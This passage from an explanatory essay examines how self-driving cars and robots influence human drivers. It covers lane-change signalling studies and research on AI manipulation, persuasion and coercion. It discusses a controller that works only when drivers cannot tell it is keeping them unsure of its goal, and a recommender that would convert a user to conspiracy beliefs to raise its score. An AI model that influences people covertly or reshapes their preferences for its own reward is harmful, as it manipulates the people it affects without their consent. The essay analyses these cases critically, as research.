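| Moves 0.75 meters toward the lane, then uses its turn signal | 100% |
| Turn signal only | 53.8% |
| Tilts its body by 2.5 degrees, then uses its turn signal | 46.1% |
| Drives alongside the gap, then uses its turn signal | 46.1% |
| No request | 0% |

Moving toward the lane was the clearest signal, but people also rated it the most aggressive. One participant felt angry that the car was trying to enter such a small gap, and others felt unsafe. Some people didn't take the tilt or the car's position beside the gap as a request.

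People may have let the car in because they understood its signal, or because it was already coming toward them. The clearest signal was also the most forceful, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

One driver in the virtual-reality study by Scarì and colleagues reported being "more cautious when the behaviour seemed more reckless," which fits the second explanation. A maneuver may therefore work partly because it seems aggressive, in which case making it gentler would also make it less effective.

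Kitahara, Saeki and Shidoji (2025), in *Behavioral and Psychological Responses of Drivers to Lane-Change Intrusions Ahead*, found that drivers in a simulator were reluctant to accept lane-change requests that felt pushy or unnatural. They recommend leaving enough distance and using an external display to show what the car will do next. With a display, researchers could test the effect of a clear signal without moving the car toward the other driver.

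Away from traffic, the drawback of legible motion can be delay. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm's movements show which goal it has inferred its user is aiming for. Users put 27 percent less effort into steering because they could see when the robot had inferred their goal correctly, but the task took 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The arm's user gets both the benefit and the delay, whereas on the road the car gets the gap and another driver puts up with the maneuver.

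### Influence without consent

A car can be courteous, safe and easy to read without its designers ever finding out whether people agree to its influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review how researchers define manipulation and find that the definitions draw on four things:

- an incentive, meaning that the system scores higher if the person changes;
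- intent, meaning that the system plans how its behavior will affect its objective;
- covertness, meaning that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them;
- harm to the person.

The 2016 planner meets the first two criteria, incentive and intent, by design. Its gradient includes a term for how the driver's reaction changes the car's reward, which gives it an incentive to influence the driver. It uses that term to choose its actions, which counts as intent here without implying that the planner has a mind. Whether the planner manipulates anyone therefore depends mostly on whether its influence is covert and whether it causes harm.

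The researchers also distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who know that something is influencing them are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A driver who sees a turn signal and makes room is being persuaded, while one who brakes because a car is already halfway over the line is being coerced, since the only other choice is a crash.

The controller by Sagheb and colleagues that keeps drivers unsure of the car's goal comes closer to manipulation, because it works only if drivers can't tell it is doing this. The robot that knocks over a bin to teach its partner is harder to classify, because the partner gets accurate information and the team scores higher, but nobody tells the partner that the robot had predicted it would fail.

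Designers may reduce harm by making a self-driving car give weight to a human driver's losses, and may reduce covertness by making the car's rule public. But a driver can know exactly what the car is doing, lose only a second, and still object to being pushed.

### Why ignoring influence doesn't remove it

Sagheb and colleagues argue that a robot among people can't avoid influencing them. Drivers may become more defensive around a car that often cuts in, and more aggressive around one that always yields. So designers can't stop a car from affecting other drivers, but they can choose how it does. Sagheb and colleagues also warn that uncontrolled influence will harm people.

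Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems in general. They distinguish removing a system's incentive to influence people, which a heavy penalty for influence could do, from hiding that incentive by having the system plan as though its actions had no effect on people. A predict-then-plan car plans this way, but real drivers still react to it.

Measuring influence also requires a baseline, which is hard to define on a road. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare how a person's preferences develop when an AI system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A recommendation system can be switched off, but a car that does nothing is still moving or blocking the lane, and other drivers react to it either way. The three alternatives for measuring courtesy have the same problem.

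The 2024 paper is about which preferences should count when an AI system can change them. In its main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen would convert him if it had at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it would get by leaving him alone.

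Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he had been a believer from the start, the system would keep him a believer, even if he later changed his mind. The researchers compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

Planning over a shorter period is also only a partial solution. A car that plans five seconds ahead can't plan to change a commuter's habits over several months, but the commuter may still learn from it to block merging cars, because its planner leaves out effects on later encounters. A planner that considers many encounters can avoid this, but it also has more ways to shape the commuter's habits to the car's advantage.

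The strictest of the eight objectives allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In the merge example, if "doing nothing" means the car stays in its lane, this rules out any encroachment, because encroaching always leaves the driver worse off. The objective could also rule out helpful influence. Someone carrying a table who doesn't know about the robot's sensor may prefer their own plan until they learn why the robot's is better, and that uninformed preference is enough to rule out the robot's influence.

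Carroll and colleagues suggest a more direct approach in the 2023 paper. A system could ask users in advance how they want it to affect them, then ask afterward whether they approve. A robot that works with the same person every day could do this, but a car can't ask a stranger at a merge, so it can only infer consent from what the driver does.

That inference can be wrong. One participant in the lane-change study by Lee and colleagues said she would let in an autonomous car more often than she would let in a human driver, because the car wouldn't be able to tell that she didn't want to. A planner that learned from her behavior would classify her as cooperative.
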